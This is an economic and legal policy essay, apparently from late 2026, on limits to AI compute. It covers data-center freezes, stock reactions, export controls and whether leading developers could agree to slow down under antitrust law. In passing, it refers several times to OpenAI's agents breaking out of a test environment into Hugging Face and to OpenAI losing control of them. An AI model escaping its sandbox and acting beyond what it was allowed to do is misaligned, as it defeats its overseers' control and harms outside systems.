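New York's construction freeze pauses state permits for data centers of at least 50 megawatts for up to a year. A 49-megawatt site would be exempt and could still do a lot of training. If each Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, the site could hold 35,000 of them. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the American reporting threshold, takes about 70 million chip-hours, so the site could finish one in 2,000 hours, or 83 days.

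New York is also unlikely to cause much scarcity on its own, because a company can rent compute in another state. Suppose developers in the toy model can build elsewhere for 60 a unit. The price of compute then cannot rise above 60, and buyers want 140 units at that price. Owners of the original 100 units earn a rent of 1,000 instead of 5,000. As more places impose a halt, the next site costs more and the rent grows. Citi counted more than 500 local bans and pauses in the United States by October, according to *From Micron to AMD, AI Stocks Crater* (Kollmann, 2026).

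In early August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop approving data centers that wanted grid connections until the state finished an audit. Sites that generate all their own power are exempt. In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, a free-market critique of such policies, Depp (2026) explains that a company in a hurry may find costly on-site generation cheaper than waiting years for a connection. But he notes that many sites with their own generation still rely on the grid for backup or balancing.

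The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect the grid. It is less attractive for competition, because a company that can finance its own power plant can keep growing while a smaller one waits. If self-powered compute cost 70 a unit in the toy model, existing owners would earn a rent of 2,000 and a startup renting compute would pay 40% more. The exemption also does nothing for AI safety, since a developer can train the same model with electricity from its own gas turbines.

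The Texas pause may block less than it seems. Depp reports that about 1,800 projects, mostly data centers, had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record peak demand. Only 28 of the 377 companies the state surveyed gave details of their plans. Many of the projects would probably never have been built, so halting them creates no scarcity.

Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa promised to stop data center construction when she takes office, until the state has written rules, according to UDN's *資料中心恐限建 科技巨擘反而受惠*, a Taiwanese report. If her halt covered self-powered sites, it would close the main way around Abbott's halt. Financial Express cites an estimate that Texas could host about a quarter of the US data center capacity due to open by 2030.

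### What share prices showed after the election

The election gave investors a reason to expect less construction, so share prices offer a rough check on the model. Under the model, owners of existing data centers should gain, while companies that rent compute or sell chips should lose. The first day's prices mostly fit these predictions, as the table shows. The figures for November 5 are approximate.

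| Company | Position | November 4 close | November 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud owner | +6.7% | −2% to −4% |
| Amazon | Cloud owner | +6.1% | −3.9% |
| Alphabet | Cloud owner and developer | About +3% | −2.7% |
| Meta | Owns data centers mainly for its own services | +1.4% | −3.4% |
| CoreWeave | Small cloud company | −10% | −11% |
| Nvidia | Chip maker | About −3% | −9% |

John Belton, a fund manager quoted by UDN, expected demand for compute to keep exceeding supply, so further limits could let Amazon and Microsoft raise prices. According to CNA's *Democrats' midterm sweep fuels $750 billion Big Tech rally*, companies could also benefit because slower construction would reduce their spending. The technology giants planned to spend more than $740 billion in 2026, which had begun to worry their shareholders.

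The differences between the companies slightly favor the scarcity explanation. Amazon, Meta and Google had been spending more cash than they brought in, but Microsoft had not. If relief about spending had been the main cause, Microsoft should have gained least, but it gained most. Meta, which needed the relief but has little compute to rent out, gained least. This is weak evidence, since it covers only four companies on one day. Apple also rose 5.3%, although it has avoided spending on that scale and has no large stock of AI compute to rent out. UDN reports that investors saw Apple as a refuge and thought that slower construction might make memory chips cheaper. Another analyst told UDN that some of the day's buying came from investors closing bets that shares would fall.

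Almost everything fell the next day. Lahiri reports in *CoreWeave and Nebius Tumble 15%* that a fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 lost nearly 5%, so the cloud owners still did better than the index. By November 9, Amazon was 7% above its level before the results and CoreWeave was down, according to EconoTimes' *Cramer Says Slower Data Center Growth Could Favor Amazon* (2026).

Investors also had doubts about AI that were unrelated to the election. IBTimes Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* notes that a Goldman Sachs basket of AI shares lost 15% in October. Moadel's *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%* (2026) reports that CoreWeave fell 11% on October 30, four days before the election, after Microsoft and Alphabet surprised investors with their spending plans. Some of CoreWeave's November losses may have continued that decline.

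CoreWeave also fits poorly with the toy model, in which any owner of existing compute gains. It already runs data centers, but investors had valued it for the ones it was going to build. Lahiri cites a CNBC reporter, who explained that many small cloud companies have borrowed against their chips and are in trouble if new sites open late. On November 4, one of CoreWeave's bonds traded as low as 79.5 cents on the dollar and yields on others passed 15%, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Drops Over 9% And Its Bonds Tumble*. A company that has to pay 15% to borrow will struggle to build even where the law allows it. Restrictions could therefore weaken Amazon's and Microsoft's smaller rivals before preventing any construction. CoreWeave still kept its expansion target the following week, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026).

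The election's effect on companies that mainly rent compute is the hardest to check, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares beforehand. Anthropic sold its shares on November 18 at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed 17% higher the next day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors were clearly not frightened away, but buyers on both days already knew the election results, so the rise doesn't show whether those results had made Anthropic more or less valuable.

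Analysts' forecasts suggest that any real shortage is some way off. UBS thought construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the American capacity due in 2028, according to CNA's *AI, data-center stocks slump as Democratic sweep clouds expansion plans*. Goldman Sachs, cited by IBTimes Australia, said short moratoria could affect about 45% of planned expansion. Chip rental prices in 2028 will be better evidence of a shortage than share prices in November 2026, particularly if researchers can compare them with rental prices in countries that kept building.

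### Chip export controls

Export controls divide American incumbents because they shift chips from foreign buyers to domestic ones. Suppose factories can make only 100 chips this year and worldwide demand sets the price at 100. If a ban removes foreign buyers who wanted 30 chips at any price, the price falls to 70. American developers pay 30% less per chip, and the chip maker's revenue drops from 10,000 to 7,000. This is roughly the conflict between Nvidia and the developers that want tighter controls.

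Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none of them had shipped. On November 16 the department issued a temporary rule on Chinese developers who instead rent restricted chips in overseas data centers.

Nvidia's share price alone cannot show what investors think of these controls, because it also reflects the company's earnings, expected demand for its chips and movements in the wider market.

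Export controls may become less effective as a safety measure over time. In Asterisk, Purser argues that long-lasting controls push China to make its own chips and to use the ones it has more efficiently.

### Safeguards

An expiry date reduces the windfall from any of these limits. In the toy model, a permanent freeze pays owners 5,000 a year, which is worth about 50,000 today at an interest rate of 10%. A one-year freeze is worth at most 5,000. In practice, the shortage would last longer than the freeze because construction takes years to restart. Owners would also have a reason to lobby for renewal. Legislators could make renewal harder by requiring a new vote and a public report on how the time had been used.

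Public or reserved compute would help entrants directly. Sastry and colleagues note that governments already subsidize access for users outside the big technology companies. If the government rented 10 of the 100 units at the market price and offered them to startups and universities at 50 each, the subsidy would cost at least 500 a year. If the recipients could not have paid the market price, other buyers would compete for the remaining 90 units, and the price would rise from 100 to 110. Building new public capacity would avoid this increase, but only if the freeze exempted it.

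The cost of frontier training also limits what such a program can do. One run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $175 million in chip rental, so a modest public cluster could support safety research and small models, but probably not a new rival to OpenAI. If a rival did emerge from the program, the government could require it to pass the same safety tests as the leading firms as a condition of access.

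Limiting how many permits a company can hold would address the problem of rich bidders. Suppose a startup could earn 60 from a permit. The leading developer could earn only 50, but would lose 20 in profits if the startup entered the market, so it would bid up to 70 and win. A cap of, say, a quarter of the permits per company would prevent the leader from buying them all. The regulator would have to decide whether Amazon's permits count toward Anthropic's total. Depp's proposals for the Texas queue, which include forfeitable deposits and construction deadlines, could also stop companies from buying permits and leaving them unused.

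Competition authorities would need to watch cloud owners that also develop models. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) worry mainly that a company will use its power in one part of the AI business to dominate another. They suggest equal access rights as one remedy. For compute, this could mean requiring Google to rent chips to outside developers on the same terms it gives its own AI division. Such a rule is hard to enforce when the division pays no visible price, so a regulator would need to see how much compute Google gave each user and how long each had waited.

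Congress could tax the windfall, as it did with CFCs. In the toy model, a tax of 45 on each existing unit would take 4,500 of the 5,000 without raising the price. Long contracts would make a real tax harder to design. An owner still collecting 50 under an old contract has received no windfall, but would lose most of its income to the tax while its tenant benefited from the cheap compute. Congress would have to base the tax on the rent each owner actually received, and exempt new construction so that companies would build again once the freeze ended.

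### Would companies just build abroad?

TNOnline reports that Anthropic told investors it was expanding its data center network overseas partly to depend less on the United States. Purser cites a projection that capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. She adds that if data centers move abroad, the United States would lose the influence that comes with having them at home, since an American inspector could not simply walk into one in Saudi Arabia.

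This objection is strong against a construction freeze but weaker against limits that apply to developers. Congress could cap an American company's training runs wherever its chips were and require it to report foreign runs. The law would not bind foreign developers. Export controls could keep them from obtaining chips, but those controls have the drawbacks already described. Because moving abroad is slow and expensive, a short freeze would probably cause less relocation than a permanent one.

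### Would fewer developers be easier to supervise?

Some market concentration may be good for safety. Vipra and Korinek point out that developers under competitive pressure may release products sooner and spend less on safety research. A company with few rivals can wait, and because it serves so much of the market, it also bears more of the losses from an accident. A regulator would also have fewer laboratories to inspect. On this view, keeping entrants out might be one reason to limit compute.

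Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that the market for the most capable models would tend toward monopoly anyway, because training costs so much and serving one more customer costs so little. If they are right, laws that protect entrants at the frontier may achieve little, and the government should regulate the remaining firms somewhat like electric utilities. Prices have not yet moved as one would expect in a monopoly. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of AI text processing fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and November 2026. It also cites research that puts open models only about four months behind closed ones.

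The supervision argument is also weaker than it sounds. If inspecting a developer costs $10 million a year, inspecting ten instead of three costs an extra $70 million, which is about 0.01% of what the technology giants planned to spend in 2026. Expert inspectors are harder to find than money, but higher pay and training could produce more of them. A regulator may also find it harder to act against a very large company. If hospitals, banks and government offices were split evenly between two developers, suspending one would disrupt half of them. Vipra and Korinek themselves warn that concentration could increase regulatory capture, and that a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures throughout the economy.

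A construction freeze is a poor way to get the benefits of concentration. It would strengthen cloud owners first and leave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google racing one another with the compute they already had. The pressure to race would ease only if the leading developers all slowed down together.

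## Agreed slowdowns and competition law

On September 12, 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive proposed that the leading developers slow down together, and acknowledged that competition law might prevent this. His slogan, "pacing the frontier," was also the title of a July letter in which employees of AI companies asked the government to act.

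### Amodei's three steps

Amodei argues that safety research needs time to catch up with AI systems that increasingly help to build their successors. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He believes a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Under pacing, companies would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

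The plan's first step is to give embedded evaluators lasting access to a company, similar to the access an employee has. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

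Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says such limits could apply to training compute, the structure of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. A footnote in the essay says that some coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

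The American Conservative quotes Amodei calling regulation of every American frontier developer the "most effective method of pacing", and he does not want to rely on the companies' goodwill. But *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express reports that he also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, because laws take time and AI advances quickly.

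### Why a company might not wait alone

Amodei says coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals.

Suppose two developers each expect to earn $10 billion in a quarter if both release a new model. If both delay, each loses $1 billion in sales. If only one delays, it loses $4 billion and its rival gains $3 billion. Each delay, by either company, also saves each of them $1 billion in expected losses from accidents. Both would therefore earn $11 billion by waiting together. But whatever its rival does, each company earns more by releasing. It earns $14 billion instead of $11 billion if the rival waits, and $10 billion instead of $7 billion if the rival releases.

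Price fixing works in the same way. Two shops would both earn more if they raised prices together, but neither dares to do it alone. Competition authorities therefore have good reason to be suspicious when rivals say they need an agreement to do something that would hurt each of them if it acted alone. Unlike price fixing, an agreed slowdown in AI might also benefit the public, through fewer accidents.

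Some developers may fear accidents enough to wait whenever a rival waits. They would only need to know that the rival was really waiting, and embedded evaluators could verify this without any promise between the companies.

Sacks replied that the leading companies could slow down without anyone's permission, and events have partly supported him. Anthropic delayed its next model, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in. But a delay of about six weeks is far shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for, and OpenAI had just lost control of its own agents. Neither case shows that a company would hold back for a year while its rivals went ahead.

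### Objections to a waiver

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares responsibility for competition law with the Justice Department. *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says* (Nylen, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of a request for relief and that the companies were "asking for barriers to entry". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes his complaint more fully: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

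Smaller competitors were worried too. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, objected to incumbents writing the rules. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers shared the concern that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

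Two officials from the Biden administration came close to Ferguson's position. Lina Khan, his predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products and that AI is not exempt from them. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". In his view, genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

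OpenAI agreed with Kanter about its own talks. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on September 15 that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. But Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure* notes that the talks appeared to be about safety in general rather than an agreement to slow down. Lehane and Amodei could therefore both be right.

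The Italian newspaper Il Foglio went further and objected to the embedded evaluators. *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Anthropic's commitment as a classic way to raise rivals' costs once the state extends it to competitors. But if Anthropic and OpenAI pay the same amount for evaluators, a mandate only removes Anthropic's disadvantage from having gone first. The objection is stronger for small developers, unless a size threshold exempts them.

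### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harm to it. Some agreements, such as price fixing and bare promises to produce less, are illegal "per se", so courts condemn them without this weighing. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a promise to limit output, in which case a good motive would probably not make it legal.

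In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense. An association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court said that a defendant can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. AI developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making much the same claim.

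A restriction is more likely to be lawful if it is "ancillary", meaning that it supports a legitimate joint project and is reasonably necessary for it. Suppose three developers write a shared test of whether models can help make bioweapons, and agree to keep the questions secret. The secrecy restricts each of them, but the test would soon be useless if developers could train their models on the questions. A promise to stop training for six months would not become ancillary just because it was in the same contract, since nobody has to stop training to run a test. A promise not to release a model that fails the test is harder to classify.

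Even an agreement that a court might eventually approve is risky, because successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that on September 18, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers brought the case and based it on the companies' public statements.

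Executives' public statements that slowing down is wise are weak evidence of an agreement, because the executives may not have promised one another to do it. The plaintiffs also have to show that they were harmed. In another recent case, a judge dismissed claims that Google's default search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed. A chatbot subscriber may find it just as hard to prove that a better model would have arrived sooner without an agreement.

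### Cooperation that the law already allows

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave joint research some protection from antitrust law, and Congress later extended the act to joint production and standards bodies. Courts must judge a qualifying project under the rule of reason. If its members notify the government, a plaintiff can recover only actual losses instead of triple damages. Developers could use this law for a joint safety laboratory. But the law generally doesn't protect promises that limit a member's other research, so developers could not use the laboratory to shield an agreement to slow their own models.

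The Justice Department and the FTC dealt with a similar problem in a 2014 statement on cybersecurity. Companies had feared that warning one another about hackers might look like collusion. The agencies said that sharing technical information, such as the signature of an attack, was unlikely to raise concerns if companies did not also share prices, output or business plans. According to Mondaq, such statements show how the agencies intend to act but do not bind private plaintiffs or state enforcers, though courts may find them persuasive. The 2014 statement also does not settle whether rivals may agree on release dates.

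A company that wants more certainty can describe a planned project to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the project. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that several existing options of this general kind give developers more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

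Rivals may also campaign together for a law. In 1961, the Supreme Court ruled in favor of railroads that had run a joint publicity campaign against truckers, partly to stop Pennsylvania from allowing heavier trucks. It held that the Sherman Act does not apply to attempts to influence legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore ask Congress together for a limit on the pace of AI development that they could not safely adopt by private contract. If Congress imposed one, they would not need an antitrust waiver to obey it. The same freedom protects lobbying of the kind Stigler described, so the resulting law may not be a good one.

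### The carmakers who agreed not to compete on clean engines

A European case shows why competition authorities distrust agreements about technology. Diesel cars emit nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. Carmakers can remove most of these by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust, but the car needs a large enough tank. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings where they agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between AdBlue refills. They also assured one another that none would clean exhaust gases much better than the law required.

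In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million after finding that they and Daimler had deprived buyers of cleaner cars. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The companies had not fixed prices, but European law also forbids agreements that limit "technical development". The Commission did not object to their work together on standardizing the opening through which drivers fill the AdBlue tank, discussing AdBlue's quality and developing software for dosing it.

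The carmakers held back a safety feature to save money and space, whereas AI developers in a slowdown would hold back capability to improve safety. But the case shows a danger in common safety standards. If the leading developers agree that passing a certain test is enough, none of them risks losing customers to a competitor that does more. An agreement should therefore set a minimum and leave each company free to exceed it and to advertise that it does.

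An American waiver would not be enough, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell in Europe and Congress cannot exempt them from European competition law.

### Four kinds of agreement

The legal risk rises as an agreement moves from sharing information about dangers toward making decisions about products. The table sorts the main types of agreement, assuming that the leading developers make them themselves.

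| Agreement | Risk in competition law | Can it bind leaders and spare entrants? | Main danger for entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | Low if the data is technical | Yes, if only leaders must report but everyone can read the warnings | Leaders keep the warnings to themselves |
| Common tests | Low to moderate | Yes, if the test is voluntary for small developers | Leaders design a test that suits their own products |
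| Joint release conditions | High | Yes, if the conditions apply only to the most capable models | Customers or cloud companies start to demand the same approval from everyone |
| Limits on training or release dates | Highest | Yes, if only the leaders sign | Leaders ask the government to extend the limits to newcomers |

Sharing incident data is the easiest form of cooperation to defend under competition law. After the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, OpenAI could have told competitors how its agents got out of the test environment and still kept secret when its next model would be ready.

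Evaluators who work inside several companies need to be more careful, because they will learn such dates. If an evaluator told OpenAI that Anthropic had postponed a training run, the two companies could coordinate without speaking to each other. In July 2026, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit claiming that Atlantic City casinos had fixed room rates by feeding private data into shared software, although another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas. Evaluators could avoid most of the risk by reporting schedules only to a regulator and publishing only their safety findings.

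Shared tests can exclude a newcomer even when the safety concern is real. In the early 1980s, a manufacturer of plastic pipes for electrical wiring wanted a private fire-safety association to approve them for its model building code. Makers of steel pipes recruited new members, who voted the plastic ones down. The steel producers had a selfish motive, but also a plausible argument, because plastic pipes might have given off toxic fumes in a fire. The Supreme Court let a verdict against a leading steel producer stand in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Developers of closed AI models could similarly design a test that no open-weight model could pass, for example by requiring developers to be able to switch off every copy.

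Joint release conditions would do more for safety, because a developer could not ignore a bad result. But they would also let competitors decide together which products reach the market. A government agency or an independent body could make that decision with much less legal risk. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed something similar in July, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers. The industry funds it, but a federal agency must approve its rules.

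Limits on training and limits on release dates most resemble an ordinary cartel, but the two kinds of limit differ greatly in how much they improve safety. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but do little about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which is one of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down. Developers would keep the best models for themselves while customers paid for older ones, which is close to the worst combination for competition.

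### A slowdown that outsiders can ignore

A private agreement binds only the companies that sign it. If the best open models are about four months behind the leaders and the leaders stop for six months, open developers could end up two months ahead. A pact among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might therefore help entrants, at least those that can afford to train such models. It would also do much less for safety, since a newcomer could release the capabilities that the leaders were holding back.

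The leaders would then have a strong reason to ask the government to bind everyone else, which explains why Ferguson objected to combining regulation with an exemption. Congress could meet his objection and keep the slowdown by imposing waiting periods only on models more capable than any already in use. Startups could still catch up, as they could under a training cap set at the largest existing run. Regulators would still need separate safety tests for models below that level, because a new model can be unsafe even if it is no more capable than an existing one.

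American law cannot bind Chinese developers. The New Indian Express discusses a mathematical model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two rivals each decide whether to race. In one outcome, both would rather pause but fear that the other will not. In another, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. In the newspaper's reading, Amodei's essay assumes that China would sprint. It says that in the model the follower stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. If so, telling Beijing what went wrong in incidents like the Hugging Face break-in may matter more than the essay's emphasis on export controls suggests.

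Verification is also harder abroad. Amodei cites the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, as a precedent for limiting the speed of AI self-improvement. Satellites could count missile launchers, but from outside, a data center training a new model looks much like one running an existing model. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but there is no sign yet that China would admit them.

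### From the September essay to December

The Justice Department was initially more welcoming than the FTC. On September 17, Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust work, said the administration was considering an update to the cybersecurity guidance and that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". None had requested one. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October 7, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go well beyond the safety talks that Lehane had said needed no waiver, and beyond the narrow waiver Amodei had requested.

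The department does not appear to have issued new guidance since. On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of a group of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several still wanted guidance, but most opposed a formal exemption. One recalled a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications", and another cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies should not weigh safety against competition. The Chamber chose the experts, so this is not a survey of the profession, and it did not name them beside their answers. But their reasons are much the same as those of Ferguson, Khan and Kanter, who otherwise have little in common.

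The only waiver bill with a visible route to becoming law is narrow. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data from their systems. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal was added to Congress's annual defense bill. If the final version keeps it, companies will be able to warn one another with less fear of lawsuits, but the proposal as described would not let them agree on how fast to develop AI. Startups would lose little, and would gain if they could also receive the warnings.

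The developers have not announced any agreement to limit training or release dates, but they have made similar commitments in parallel. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and the White House accord of September 29 recommended similar steps to the other companies that signed it. In his November essay, Amodei instead proposes putting pacing into law. In the outline that Hot Air reproduces, the government could block training or release only through a defined administrative process. Such a law would apply even to a competitor that had refused to join any pact, and officials accountable to voters would decide who must slow down, instead of the companies that are ahead.
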